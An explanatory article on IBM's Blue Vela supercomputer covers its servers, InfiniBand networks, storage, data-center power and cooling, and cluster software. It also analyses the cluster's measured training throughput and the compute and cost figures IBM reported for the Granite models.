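# Blue Vela, the IBM supercomputer that trained the Granite models

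## What Blue Vela is and why IBM built it

Blue Vela is a supercomputer that IBM uses to train Granite, its family of language models. Most Granite models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. IBM designed the machine with the server maker Dell and the chip maker NVIDIA, installed it in an existing data center and put it into production on 1 April 2024. Each server has eight NVIDIA H100 processors.

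Blue Vela is easy to confuse with Vela, an older cluster that IBM also runs. Vela is part of IBM Cloud, the company's business of renting out computers, and differs from Blue Vela in nearly every design decision. IBM trained its models for writing software on both clusters, according to *Granite Code Models* (2024).

### Why training takes many GPUs

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that followed, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds use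 better text, worked examples of instructions and answers, and finally feedback about which answers people prefer.

The IBM engineer Seelam, in *Insights Gained from Delivering Two Generations of AI Supercomputers and Storage Solutions*, gives the usual rule for how much arithmetic all this takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the number of FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error.

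In its transparency report, a set of answers to Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM estimates that the final training run of Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 5.76 × 10²³, within two percent of IBM's figure. Developers often use the same rule to calculate their processors' speed, so the match may be more a check on the arithmetic than independent confirmation of the estimate. IBM also reports that the run took 832,102 GPU-hours. A GPU is a processor that does many calculations in parallel, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. IBM used 768 H100 GPUs for the run, which would have taken a single H100 about 95 years.

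The simplest way to split training across GPUs is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. Each GPU calculates its own corrections to the parameters. The GPUs then combine these corrections over the network, in an operation called an all-reduce, and all make the same update. If a model is too large for one GPU's memory, each GPU instead stores a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest from the others as needed. By Seelam's figures, using full copies sends about twice the model's size in data across the network, and using slices sends about three times its size.

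The network therefore matters a great deal, and one bad server can slow down all the others. IBM's engineers saw this on Vela while training a 20-billion-parameter Granite model on 768 GPUs in 96 servers. A power fault in one server cut each of its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150. The whole job then ran almost three times slower because the healthy servers had to wait for the faulty one at every step.

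Running a finished model for users, called inference or serving, places different demands on hardware than training does. According to Seelam, a training job uses from ten to more than 500 high-end GPUs for weeks or months. A request to a finished model may need only a fraction of one GPU, but there are thousands of requests, and each must be answered in under a second. It also helps to have the hardware in many places, close to users.

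### Vela and Blue Vela

IBM came to use Vela for both training and serving models. The cluster went into service in 2022 as a set of virtual machines, software that makes a physical server behave like one or more independent computers. *A Peek at IBM’s AI Training Infrastructure* (Spriggs and Belgodere, 2024) explains that virtual machines were attractive because operators can quickly replace the software on them, which lets them move a server between training and serving.

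Vela's nodes communicate over Ethernet, the ordinary network technology of cloud data centers, and IBM's engineers defended that choice. AIwire (2023) quoted them citing Microsoft's supercomputer for OpenAI as an example of a traditional design, which drives "technology choices that increase cost and limit deployment flexibility." They said that giving Vela its own network in the style of InfiniBand, a low-delay technology for linking servers, "would defeat the purpose of this exercise." They made this argument in February, but before the end of the year IBM had started work on a cluster built around InfiniBand.

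The engineers had objected because they wanted to operate Vela as part of a cloud. IBM did not want that for Blue Vela, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. The table compares the two clusters as they were in 2024.

| | Vela | Blue Vela |
|---|---|---|
| In use since | 2022 | April 2024 |
| GPUs | NVIDIA A100, eight per node | NVIDIA H100, eight per node |
| Network for training traffic | Ethernet, 400 gigabits per second per node | InfiniBand, 3,200 gigabits per second per node |
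| Software on a node | Virtual machines | An operating system directly on the server |
| Location | IBM Cloud | On premises, with IBM Research responsible for every layer |
| Work | Training, tuning and serving models | Training, with related tuning and testing |
| Design | New engineering at most layers | NVIDIA's reference design, with changes |

The row on GPUs is out of date. Tarasov (2025), also of IBM, describes a Vela line that includes H100 and H200 servers alongside the A100s, so readers can no longer identify which cluster a document is about by the type of GPU. Ethernet, virtual machines and IBM Cloud are still signs that the cluster is Vela.

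IBM usually describes Blue Vela as "dedicated to training", which is also only loosely accurate. Large training runs are its main work, but Spriggs and Belgodere mention substantial fine-tuning and testing, as well as work to let models handle longer texts and to compress them to run on less hardware.

### Why IBM runs both, and why it chose a proven design

IBM keeps two clusters partly for commercial reasons. It can install Vela's design in IBM Cloud data centers around the world, sell access to it, and shift GPUs between training and serving as business requires. IBM's AI platform, watsonx.ai, was developed on Vela and went on general sale in July 2023. IBM gave up this flexibility with Blue Vela in exchange for a cluster that it could build quickly and use for its largest training jobs.

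IBM urgently needed more computing capacity. According to Seelam, IBM set out in 2023 to double Vela's capacity and make its workloads run at least twice as fast. It began the Blue Vela project the same year. IBM says the first part of Blue Vela to come online roughly doubled the GPU capacity its research division had for training in 2023.

IBM's measurements suggest that Vela was not too slow. Running in virtual machines slowed it by less than 5 percent. On a 13-billion-parameter Granite model spread over 256 GPUs, each A100 sustained 140 trillion operations per second, against 135 to 142 trillion in a published benchmark that used A100s and InfiniBand for models of similar size. At larger scale, Mohan, Walkup and colleagues (2025) report in *Vela* about 80 percent of the ideal throughput for a 50-billion-parameter model on roughly 1,500 GPUs. These are IBM's results on its own machine,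 and the models in the benchmark were not quite the same as Granite, but the results make it hard to argue that IBM turned to InfiniBand because Vela's Ethernet had failed.

Vela did take a lot of engineering effort. Mohan and colleagues wanted to know whether off-the-shelf servers and mostly open-source software could match a purpose-built cluster. They found that they largely could, but much of their paper describes the problems they had along the way. For good speed, a GPU has to pass data directly to the network card, but the security rules that keep virtual machines apart send that data through the server's main processor. The team had to change settings in several layers of the system to avoid this. A bug in the Linux kernel delayed some training steps by several seconds. At one point, a speed limit the engineers had put on a node's administrative traffic interacted with new network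 card firmware and cut all-reduce performance by as much as 90 percent. Mohan and colleagues add that server vendors commonly do not test their AI machines with virtualization, so each new generation of hardware can bring more problems like these.

IBM wanted to do less custom engineering on Blue Vela than it had on Vela. It wanted to give researchers enough GPUs as soon as possible, so its engineers decided to follow NVIDIA's published design for large H100 clusters and develop their own solutions only where they had to. NVIDIA's design includes network management software that detects failing links and slowed GPUs, whereas on Vela IBM had needed to build its own monitoring. IBM Research had also used InfiniBand for more than a decade, including in Summit and Sierra, the supercomputers it helped deliver to two US national laboratories in 2018. Spriggs and Belgodere write that the operating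 system, job scheduler and file system were similarly chosen for their "proven track record at scale".

The decision for Blue Vela therefore looks mainly like one about time and risk. Ethernet was catching up anyway. Seelam lists a second generation of Vela for 2024, with H100s and an Ethernet network rated at 3.2 terabits per second, the same nominal speed as Blue Vela's InfiniBand. Comparing the speeds of the original Vela and Blue Vela can't show which approach is better, because IBM changed the GPU, the network and the use of virtual machines all at once.

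### From project to working machine

IBM began the project in 2023 by comparing hardware, network designs and possible sites. Blue Vela went into production use on 1 April 2024, and on 6 May IBM released the first models it had trained there. In July IBM published an engineering paper on both clusters, which remains the fullest description of Blue Vela.

IBM's documents differ on when the machine was finished. According to the July paper, engineers were still connecting equipment and expected to add more compute pods, the large blocks of servers used to expand the cluster, through the end of 2024. Spriggs and Belgodere, writing on 1 August, describe Blue Vela as "completed in the Summer of 2024". Perhaps they meant the part that researchers were already using, or perhaps IBM had installed the remaining pods early or dropped them. Their post gives no GPU count that would settle this, so "completed"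 is weak evidence that every planned pod had arrived, which matters for any estimate of the cluster's total size.

### Where the evidence comes from

Almost everything known about Blue Vela comes from IBM or its suppliers. Most of the engineering detail is in the July 2024 paper, and the post by Spriggs and Belgodere supplements it. IBM staff wrote both and are in the best position to know what they installed and why, but the paper dates from the first months of operation, so some of it describes plans and early results.

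Training records are a second kind of evidence. When IBM releases a model, it often states which cluster it used, how many GPUs, and for how long, as *Granite Code Models* does in part. These records show how IBM used the machine, but only for the runs it chose to report. They also stopped covering Blue Vela alone when IBM later added a cluster of newer NVIDIA processors from the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave's account of the results is a customer success story, a format that selects favorable results.

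Only estimates are available for electricity, carbon and water. Most come from IBM's transparency report, where the company multiplied GPU-hours by a power figure for the GPU and an allowance for the rest of the data center. The report is IBM's own account, not an outside audit by Stanford. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), IBM was one of seven companies that submitted their own reports, while the Stanford team prepared those of six others. Stanford's transparency index awards points for disclosure rather than accuracy, so IBM earned the point for energy by giving a figure and a clear method.

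## IBM's account of the design: servers, networks, storage and data center

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, July 2024) is an IBM engineering paper that describes Blue Vela down to the network ports on each server. It is good evidence of which parts IBM bought and how its engineers connected them. It is weaker evidence of how well the parts work together, because most of the hardware speeds it gives for Blue Vela are manufacturers' ratings and all its network measurements come from Vela.

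### From one server to 1,024 GPUs

Each compute node is a Dell PowerEdge XE9680 server. Its eight H100 GPUs have 80 GB of fast memory each and do nearly all the arithmetic. Two 48-core Intel processors with 2 TB of memory run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs, and eight flash drives provide about 27 TB of local storage. The node also has ten 400-gigabit-per-second network adapters. Eight serve one GPU each, and the other two connect the node to shared storage.

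GPUs in the same node communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips. In its reference design for H100 clusters, NVIDIA (2023) gives NVLink's speed as 900 GB/s per GPU, counting both directions. A GPU can therefore send 450 GB/s to other GPUs in its node, but it can send only 50 GB/s through its network adapter to the rest of the cluster. For this reason, engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the node. When IBM trained a 20-billion-parameter Granite code model on Vela, groups of four GPUs split the arithmetic of each layer and exchanged results over NVLink. Four of these groups together held one copy of the model, and 48 copies ran in parallel on 768 GPUs.

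IBM groups 32 Blue Vela nodes into a scalable unit of 256 GPUs, and four units into a compute pod of 128 nodes, or 1,024 GPUs. These sizes come from NVIDIA's design, but NVIDIA leaves one node out of each pod to free switch ports for the network management software, which reduces the pod to 127 nodes and 1,016 GPUs. IBM counts 128 nodes and doesn't explain where the management software connects. IBM did report a training job on 1,024 GPUs, but this doesn't confirm the count because some of those GPUs could have been in a second pod.

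### Four separate networks

Blue Vela's nodes connect to four networks, as in NVIDIA's design.

| Network | Technology | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | InfiniBand, eight 400 Gb/s adapters per node | Data passing between GPUs during training |
| Storage | InfiniBand, two 400 Gb/s adapters per node | Training text and saved copies of models |
| In-band | Ethernet, 100 Gb/s | Job scheduling and monitoring |
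| Out-of-band | Ethernet, 1 Gb/s | Administrators' access to servers, switches and power units |

GPU traffic gets its own network because it comes in bursts, when all the GPUs in a job send data at nearly the same moment and wait for the slowest. If files traveled over the same cables, one job saving several hundred gigabytes could delay another. The out-of-band network lets administrators restart a server whose operating system has crashed. Separate networks are common practice, and Van Patten writes in *Announcing IBM Cloud cluster network for NVIDIA accelerated computing* that a properly tuned AI system needs at least three.

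IBM's paper describes the in-band network as a 100-gigabit network but lists only two 25-gigabit links on each compute node. The management servers, which run services such as scheduling and monitoring, have four 100-gigabit links each, so the 100-gigabit figure probably applies to them and to the switches. NVIDIA recommends 100-gigabit links for compute nodes too. IBM seems to have saved some money by using slower links for traffic that has little effect on training speed.

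### How GPUs exchange their results

The compute network's most important task is the all-reduce, which combines the GPUs' corrections to the model. One common method arranges the GPUs in a ring and divides each GPU's list of corrections into as many pieces as there are GPUs. The GPUs pass pieces to their neighbors, adding their own numbers to each piece they receive, until each GPU holds the finished sum for one piece. They then pass the finished pieces around the ring until every GPU has all of them. With n GPUs, each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the length of its list, a factor that also appears in the NVIDIA benchmark code quoted in the forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* For large n, this is about twice the data, which matches Seelam's figure.

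Eight adapters at 400 gigabits per second give each node 3.2 terabits per second for GPU traffic, or 50 GB/s per GPU. Suppose a GPU holds 1 GB of gradients, which are corrections to 500 million parameters at two bytes each. To combine them with those of its counterparts in many other nodes, it sends about 2 GB, which takes at least 40 milliseconds. The same exchange would take at least 320 milliseconds on the original Vela, where eight GPUs shared 400 gigabits per second.

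This calculation assumes that the eight GPUs in a node hold gradients for eight different parts of the model. If all eight hold gradients for the same part, they can first add the gradients together over NVLink and then each send an eighth of the result over the network, which reduces the network time to about 5 milliseconds. Training programs can also avoid some of the waiting by sending finished gradients while the GPUs calculate others.

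Real exchanges run below the nominal speed. For large messages among 1,024 of Vela's GPUs, Gershon and colleagues measured 20 to 30 GB/s on nodes with a nominal 50 GB/s. For 8 MB messages they measured only 2 GB/s, because the delay in starting each transfer matters more for small messages. They published no such measurements for Blue Vela, so 40 milliseconds is only a lower limit. Communication time could matter a good deal. Slides by SPCL (2025), a research group at ETH Zurich, cite a test in which communication took half of each training step, although that test involved fine-tuning a small model of 1 billion parameters.

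### How IBM wired the compute network

IBM says Blue Vela's compute network is a non-blocking fat tree with rail-optimized wiring. These terms describe the cable layout, and NVIDIA's pod design illustrates both.

The GPUs in each node can be numbered from one to eight. Within a 32-node unit, all the GPUs with the same number connect to the same switch, and each number has a separate switch. Each set of GPUs with the same number is a rail. This layout suits all-reduces because, as NVIDIA explained for an older cluster, a GPU mostly exchanges data with the GPUs that have the same number in other nodes. Within a unit, that data passes through only one switch.

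Data for another unit has to go up a level. A pod has 32 of these lower switches, called leaf switches, and 16 spine switches above them that link the leaves together. In NVIDIA's design, 1,024 cables run from the nodes to the leaves, and another 1,024 of the same speed run from the leaves to the spines. The upper level can therefore carry everything the GPUs can send, even if they all send at once, which is what "non-blocking" means. The tree is "fat" because its total capacity doesn't shrink toward the top. Many networks save money by running fewer cables upward, on the assumption that not all machines will be busy at the same time. That assumption would be wrong at every step of training, but NVIDIA does run fewer cables upward on its storage network, where the nodes' connections exceed the upward capacity by about four to three.

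Two levels of switches are enough for two pods. By four pods, NVIDIA's design has a third level, so data travels further between distant nodes. IBM doesn't say whether Blue Vela has a third level.

Some outside evidence suggests that this kind of wiring works. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs with the same two features and 800 gigabits per second per server, a quarter of Blue Vela's figure. It reports a speedup of more than 95 percent of the ideal when training on a thousand GPUs. But it doesn't name the type of GPU, and slower GPUs need less network bandwidth, so the result doesn't show how well Blue Vela's network performs.

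### Storage

IBM removes duplicates from its training text, filters it and converts it to tokens in a separate cloud system, so Blue Vela's storage mainly delivers the tokens to the GPUs and saves checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model and its training state, from which a job can restart after a failure.

Blue Vela began with two IBM Storage Scale System 6000 appliances, and the cluster's team was the first to deploy this product. Each appliance has 48 flash drives of 30 TB, so the two hold 2,880 TB, or 2.88 petabytes (PB), including the space needed for extra data that protects files against drive failures. *IBM SSS6000*, a page of notes on supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's website, lists up to 793 TB of usable space in a full appliance with one such protection scheme, or about 1.6 PB for two.

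IBM rates each appliance at up to 310 GB/s for reads and 155 GB/s for writes, or 620 and 310 GB/s for the two together. NVIDIA's most demanding guideline for a four-unit cluster, meant for work such as training on uncompressed images, is 500 GB/s for reads and 250 GB/s for writes. Its guideline for language models is 60 and 30 GB/s. IBM bought about ten times the speed that one pod needs for text, and says it wanted room for growth as its researchers explore other kinds of data. A trillion tokens, stored as four-byte numbers, take up 4 TB. The two appliances could deliver them in under seven seconds at their rated speed, while training on them takes days or weeks.

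Checkpoints are more demanding because training usually stops while the GPUs save them. A guide from IBM gives the size of a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model as 14 TB, or 14 bytes per parameter. This fits a common arrangement in which the program saves a two-byte working copy of each parameter, a more precise four-byte copy, and two four-byte averages that it uses to decide the next adjustment. At this rate, a checkpoint for a 34-billion-parameter model is 476 GB, and the shortest time to save it is:

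476 GB ÷ 310 GB/s ≈ 1.5 seconds

This holds only if both appliances write at their full rated speed, the data is spread evenly between them, and no other job is using them. The nodes would not limit the write speed, since each has 100 GB/s of storage bandwidth and four could supply the data.

The ratings are optimistic. IBM's *Accelerated infrastructure for artificial intelligence, high-performance computing, analytics, and hybrid cloud*, a May 2024 data sheet, states that the performance figures come from sample programs in a controlled environment and that customers may not get the same results. Lockwood's notes cite another IBM document with much lower figures, 171 GB/s for reads and 112 GB/s for writes. The number of network adapters could partly explain the gap. IBM (2026) recommends eight 400-gigabit adapters per appliance for clusters like this one, and an appliance with four could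 not send more than 200 GB/s. IBM hasn't published how many adapters Blue Vela's appliances have. Even at the lower write speed, the checkpoint would take only about two seconds.

On Vela, where IBM measured 15 GB/s for writes, it would take about 32 seconds. Faster saving lets a job save more often, and so lose less work when something breaks. IBM sets the interval on Vela with Young's formula:

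t = √(2δM)

Here δ is the time to save a checkpoint, M is the average time between failures, and t is the best interval between checkpoints. About 2 percent of Vela's servers crashed each month. At that rate, a job on 128 nodes would lose a node roughly every 12 days. The formula gives an interval of about 2.2 hours with Vela's storage and about half an hour with Blue Vela's at its rated speed. A failure erases half an interval of work on average, so the loss falls from over an hour to about 15 minutes. H100 servers may fail more or less often than Vela's, and not every failure is a crash, so these figures are only illustrative.

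The storage network has room for 32 appliances, and IBM can attach enclosures of slower hard disks to each one. According to the data sheet, an enclosure holds up to 91 disks of 22 TB each, or about 2 PB. Gershon and colleagues give the capacity of an enclosure as "up to 22TB", which must be a slip, because that is the capacity of a single disk.

### Fitting the machine into an existing building

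IBM compared three sites by what they would cost to prepare and run, whether they could hold the servers, and how soon they would be ready. It chose an existing facility that had only about half the power and cooling Blue Vela needed, spread over three adjacent rooms.

IBM usually cools dense racks with rear-door heat exchangers, which use chilled water to cool the air as it leaves the servers. The site had no water supply for them, so the room's air had to carry away all the heat. The InfiniBand cables could be no longer than 50 meters, so IBM's engineers couldn't spread the servers out to make cooling easier. They had to keep the racks close together and still get enough air through them.

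IBM planned the layout with a digital twin, which Semiconductor Engineering defines as a virtual replica of a data center that combines its geometry, computer equipment, cooling and electrical supply in one simulation. IBM used the twin to compare arrangements by performance, cost and environmental effect before it moved any racks. The final layout has four compute nodes in each rack, so a pod fills 32 racks, and it comes within half a meter of the cable-length limit. NVIDIA's version of a four-node rack draws more than 40 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat.

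The engineers moved the racks to where the building's existing airflow could serve them and built custom enclosures to keep hot and cold air apart. They sealed the openings for cables and power cords, the undersides of the racks, and the gaps between racks and enclosures. This was to stop hot exhaust air from drifting back to the front of a rack and entering the servers again, and to stop cold air from bypassing the servers. They used simulations of average and worst-case heat to decide where to put the perforated floor tiles that let in cold air. A simulation study by Cadence and Microsoft also found that small leaks from cabinets can have an outsized effect on cooling, though Cadence sells software for such simulations and so has an interest in the finding.

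Finding enough power was harder. Data centers normally have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that runs the computers in an outage until generators start. They also keep spare electrical capacity so the computers can keep running if one supply line fails. IBM bypassed the UPS and the main redundancy features, which raised the available power by about 70 percent. If the site started with half the power IBM needed, the bypass brought it to roughly 85 percent. IBM planned to add the rest in steps over nine months, and to restore the batteries, generators and redundancy toward the end of 2024. It has not published confirmation that it did so.

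Gershon and colleagues don't discuss the risk of the bypass, but without the bypassed equipment, even a brief power interruption could have shut down every server on the affected line and stopped any training job using one of them. A single failed component or electrical maintenance could have done the same. This risk is tolerable for a training cluster. With a checkpoint every half hour, a 1,024-GPU job would lose about 256 GPU-hours of work on average in an outage, plus the time to restart, and no customers were waiting for answers from the machine. A sudden loss of power to the storage appliances or management servers would have been more serious, since it could damage files or leave the whole cluster unusable for longer. IBM doesn't say whether those machines kept their backup power.

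On Vela, IBM had used spare power without giving up protection. A Vela rack has two 20-kilowatt power lines, and each server draws up to 6 kilowatts, so only three servers could run safely at full power if one line failed, but IBM installed six. If a power unit fails, the servers cut their consumption to 3.2 kilowatts each, or 19.2 kilowatts in total, within about two seconds, before the circuit breakers on the remaining line trip. This required custom firmware and extensive testing, whereas the bypass at Blue Vela made power available sooner.

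### Software for running the cluster

IBM kept Blue Vela's software simple. A program called xCAT installs Red Hat Enterprise Linux on the compute nodes. The operating system runs entirely in memory, so administrators can restore a faulty node to a clean state in minutes by restarting it. IBM's LSF software assigns jobs to nodes, taking GPU faults into account. If a node fails, LSF puts the job back in the queue, provided the user has marked it as safe to rerun. A job that needs hundreds of GPUs may never start if small jobs keep taking the free ones, but holding GPUs idle for it wastes them. Spriggs and Belgodere write that IBM tested different rules for balancing large and small jobs in a simulator before using them on the cluster.

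The monitoring system collects 1,180 metrics, reading those from the GPUs every five seconds and those from the rest of the server every minute. IBM keeps the full data for 30 days, five-minute figures for up to 90 days and hourly figures for up to a year. The readings include electricity use, from the power units in the racks down to single GPUs. A GPU that draws less power than its neighbors, for example, may have slowed down and be delaying a whole job. Spriggs and Belgodere's team linked the readings to LSF's records so that operators can see which job a faulty node belongs to. IBM can therefore measure how fast its training jobs run and how much power they draw, but it has published very little of this data.

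## Training records: measured speed and the Granite models

IBM has published four speed figures for Blue Vela, all from its first months in production. Gershon and colleagues report them in tokens per day. The last two columns of this table convert them to FLOPs using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Training job | GPUs | Tokens per day | Trillion FLOPs per second, per GPU | Utilization |
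|---|---|---|---|---|
| dolomite-FSDP | 256 | 321 billion | Model size not given | Model size not given |
| Granite 34B | 448 | 47 billion | 248 | 25% |
| Granite 20B (Megatron) | 512 | 94.8 billion | 257 | 26% |
| Granite 34B (Megatron) | 1,024 | 90.8 billion | 209 | 21% |

Megatron is NVIDIA's software for splitting a model across GPUs. Dolomite is IBM's own training code, and FSDP is the method in which each GPU stores a slice of the parameters. For the 20B job, the calculation is:

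6 × 20 billion × 94.8 billion ≈ 1.14 × 10²² FLOPs per day

Dividing this total by 86,400 seconds and 512 GPUs gives 257 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU. An H100's theoretical peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion, so utilization was 26 percent.

These percentages are slightly too low because the rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The layer counts and text lengths in *Granite Code Models* imply that attention adds about 13 percent to the arithmetic for both model sizes. Counting it would raise the figure to about 29 percent for the 20B job and about 24 percent for the 34B job.

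The dolomite job processed by far the most tokens, probably because its model was small. Each GPU handled about 14,500 tokens per second. Even at its theoretical peak, an H100 could train a model of at most about 11 billion parameters at that speed. At 25 percent utilization, the model would have had about 3 billion parameters.

The two 34B jobs give a rough idea of how well training scaled. The larger job had 2.3 times as many GPUs and processed 1.9 times as many tokens, about 85 percent of what perfect scaling would give. Only the larger job is labeled as using Megatron, so different software may account for some of the gap.

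Gershon and colleagues call the results preliminary and expected a further 25 to 30 percent gain from software improvements, which would have brought the 20B job to about 33 percent utilization. Their summary gives the range as 90 to 321 billion tokens a day, but this leaves out the 47 billion their table lists for the smaller 34B job. They also write that Blue Vela was 5 percent faster "out-of-the-box" than other systems of the same configuration, but they don't identify those systems or the model they tested, so the 5 percent is not useful evidence.

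A comparison with Vela is more informative, because IBM trained a 20B code model on both machines. The Vela run processed 2.1 trillion tokens in 46 days on 768 A100s. Per GPU, the Blue Vela job was 3.1 times as fast. An H100's peak speed is about 3.2 times an A100's, so the newer chip could explain the whole gain. The comparison also somewhat favors Blue Vela, because the Vela figure is an average over a full run, including interruptions, while the Blue Vela figure may come from a few good days.

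### Which Granite Code models ran on Blue Vela

The first models IBM released from Blue Vela were the Granite Code models of May 2024, with 3, 8, 20 and 34 billion parameters. *Granite Code Models* credits both clusters but doesn't specify which sizes were trained on each. The run records in Gershon and colleagues' paper provide part of this information.

The 34B model has the clearest link to Blue Vela, since both of its recorded jobs ran there. IBM built it from the 20B model as it stood after 1.6 trillion tokens of training. It made two copies of the model's 52 layers, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked them to make a model with 88 layers. IBM then trained the new model on another 1.9 trillion tokens. This would take 21 days at the speed of the 1,024-GPU job, or 40 days at the speed of the 448-GPU job. Only the faster speed fits into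 the 35 days between the start of production and the release.

IBM probably used both clusters to train the 20B model. The Vela run covered 2.1 trillion tokens, but the released model was trained on 3.5 trillion. The remaining 1.4 trillion would have taken about 15 days at the speed IBM recorded on Blue Vela. If the early training was on Vela, the 34B model also inherited some of its training from that older cluster.

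The evidence suggests that the 8B code model was trained on Vela. IBM lists a Vela run called Granite-8B with 4 trillion tokens, the same amount used in the first phase of the code model's training. IBM doesn't label the run as a code model, so the match isn't certain. There is no comparable record for the 3B model.

### Granite 3.0 and the 120-day puzzle

Granite 3.0, released on 21 October 2024, is the best-documented use of Blue Vela. The family has four models, and IBM's *Granite-3.0-8B-Base* model card names Blue Vela as the training cluster for all of them. IBM trained the 8B model on 10 trillion tokens from a broad mix of sources, then on 2 trillion higher-quality tokens.

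IBM's transparency report lists 768 H100s, 832,102 GPU-hours and 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs for this run. The Stanford index allows estimates and requires only one significant figure for most of these quantities, so the extra digits don't mean that IBM measured the values precisely.

IBM says it based the FLOP estimate on a "measured throughput" of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per GPU-hour. That number can be reconstructed without measuring any arithmetic. The model card gives the size and token count of each model in the family. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count in the rule:

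| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | FLOPs by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.80 × 10²³ |
| 8B | 8.1 billion | 12 trillion | 5.83 × 10²³ |
| 1B mixture-of-experts | 0.4 billion | 10 trillion | 0.24 × 10²³ |
| 3B mixture-of-experts | 0.8 billion | 10 trillion | 0.48 × 10²³ |

The total is 8.35 × 10²³ FLOPs, matching IBM's figure for the whole family. Dividing it by the 1.23 million GPU-hours IBM counts for the four runs gives 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per GPU-hour. IBM seems to have measured the hours, calculated the FLOPs from the rule, and applied the family's average speed to the 8B model. The 8B model's own figure would be 5.83 × 10²³ FLOPs, 3 percent more than IBM reported. Its utilization is 19 or 20 percent, depending on the figure used. That is lower than in the three Granite jobs of spring 2024, so it shows no sign of the improvement IBM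 had expected.

IBM's figure for the length of the run is harder to understand. If 768 GPUs ran continuously, they would use up the reported hours in:

832,102 ÷ (768 × 24) ≈ 45 days

IBM reports 120 days of training, but it can't have kept 768 GPUs busy for all that time. That would be 2.2 million GPU-hours, which would put utilization at about 7 percent, far below anything else IBM recorded on the machine.

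Several things could explain the 75-day gap. IBM may have used all 768 GPUs for only part of the time, averaging about 290 over the 120 days. It may have paused the run, for example to settle the mix of text for the second stage. The 120 days may also include later work on the model, such as training it to follow instructions, while the GPU-hours cover only the main run. Or the GPU-hours may leave out time lost to failures and restarts, though it would take a great many failures to fill the gap. Some combination of these seems most likely. The GPU-hours are the better basis for other calculations, since they give a plausible speed and are consistent with IBM's cost figures.

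### Blue Vela against Vela on an 8B model

The Granite-8B run on Vela allows a second comparison between the clusters.

| | Granite-8B on Vela | Granite 3.0 8B on Blue Vela |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,024 A100s | 768 H100s |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 12 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 768,856 | 832,102 |
| Tokens per GPU-hour | 5.2 million | 14.4 million |

Blue Vela processed about 2.8 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as Vela. The models differ slightly in size, and IBM's software changed between the runs. The GPU-hours may also be counted differently. Vela's GPU-hour figure is close to 1,024 GPUs multiplied by 31 full days, so it includes time lost to failures, which IBM puts at less than 10 percent for Vela. If Blue Vela's figure excludes such time, its true advantage is a little smaller.

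This gain, like the one in the 20B comparison, is slightly below the 3.2-fold difference in the chips' peak speeds. Blue Vela's network is eight times as fast as the original Vela's, but the GPUs alone could account for the speedup in both comparisons. A slower network might still have held the H100s back, because faster GPUs finish their calculations sooner and need to exchange results more often.

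### What it took to develop Granite 3.0

The final training runs were a small part of the work. IBM estimates that it used 7.7 million GPU-hours to develop the Granite 3.0 family, including experiments. It also gives a percentage breakdown by activity and separately estimates the cost of the 8B model at $10 million.

| Activity | Share of GPU-hours | GPU-hours | Cost assigned to the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
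| Choosing the data mixture | 37% | 2.85 million | $4 million |
| Tuning training settings | 17% | 1.31 million | $2 million |
| Final pre-training runs | 16% | 1.23 million | $2 million |
| Post-training | 16% | 1.23 million | $2 million |
| Miscellaneous | 14% | 1.08 million | Not listed |

Pre-training is the main phase of training, and post-training covers the later rounds on instructions and preferred answers. The 16 percent for pre-training matches the combined hours of the four final runs, which is good evidence that the percentages apply to these 7.7 million hours.

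The largest share went to deciding how much web text, code, mathematics and other material to include. IBM first trained thousands of tiny models, with 10 million parameters each, on random mixtures. For the second stage, it needed models large enough to do useful tasks, so it ran a few hundred trials with the 2B model on 30 billion tokens each. At the speed of the 2B model's final run, each trial would take about 480 GPU-hours. Three hundred trials would take 144,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the hours in this category. Each tiny model needed much less computing, so IBM must have done a lot of other data work that it hasn't described in detail.

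IBM calculated the $10 million by assuming a market price of $2.25 per H100 hour. At that price, the 8B model's final run cost $1.87 million, and all 7.7 million hours cost $17.3 million. IBM assigned the 8B model 68 percent of the cost of work shared between models, matching its share of the final training hours. Applying that percentage to all hours except the miscellaneous ones gives $10.1 million. The estimate follows from IBM's GPU-hours if "data processing" in the cost answer means the data-mixture work in the table.

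The $10 million is what the computing would have cost at rental prices. IBM owned the cluster, so its actual cost depended on what it paid for the hardware, how long it keeps using it, and the cost of power, space and staff. The estimate leaves out researchers' salaries and license fees for data. It includes the experiments as well as the final run, which accounts for only about a fifth of the total.

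### Granite 3.1 to the Granite 4.0 preview

IBM kept using Blue Vela for Granite until at least spring 2025. It names the cluster in its model cards for *Granite-3.1-8B-Base* and *Granite-3.3-2B-Base*, the latter dated April 2025. Granite 3.2 came out between them, so IBM very likely trained it there too.

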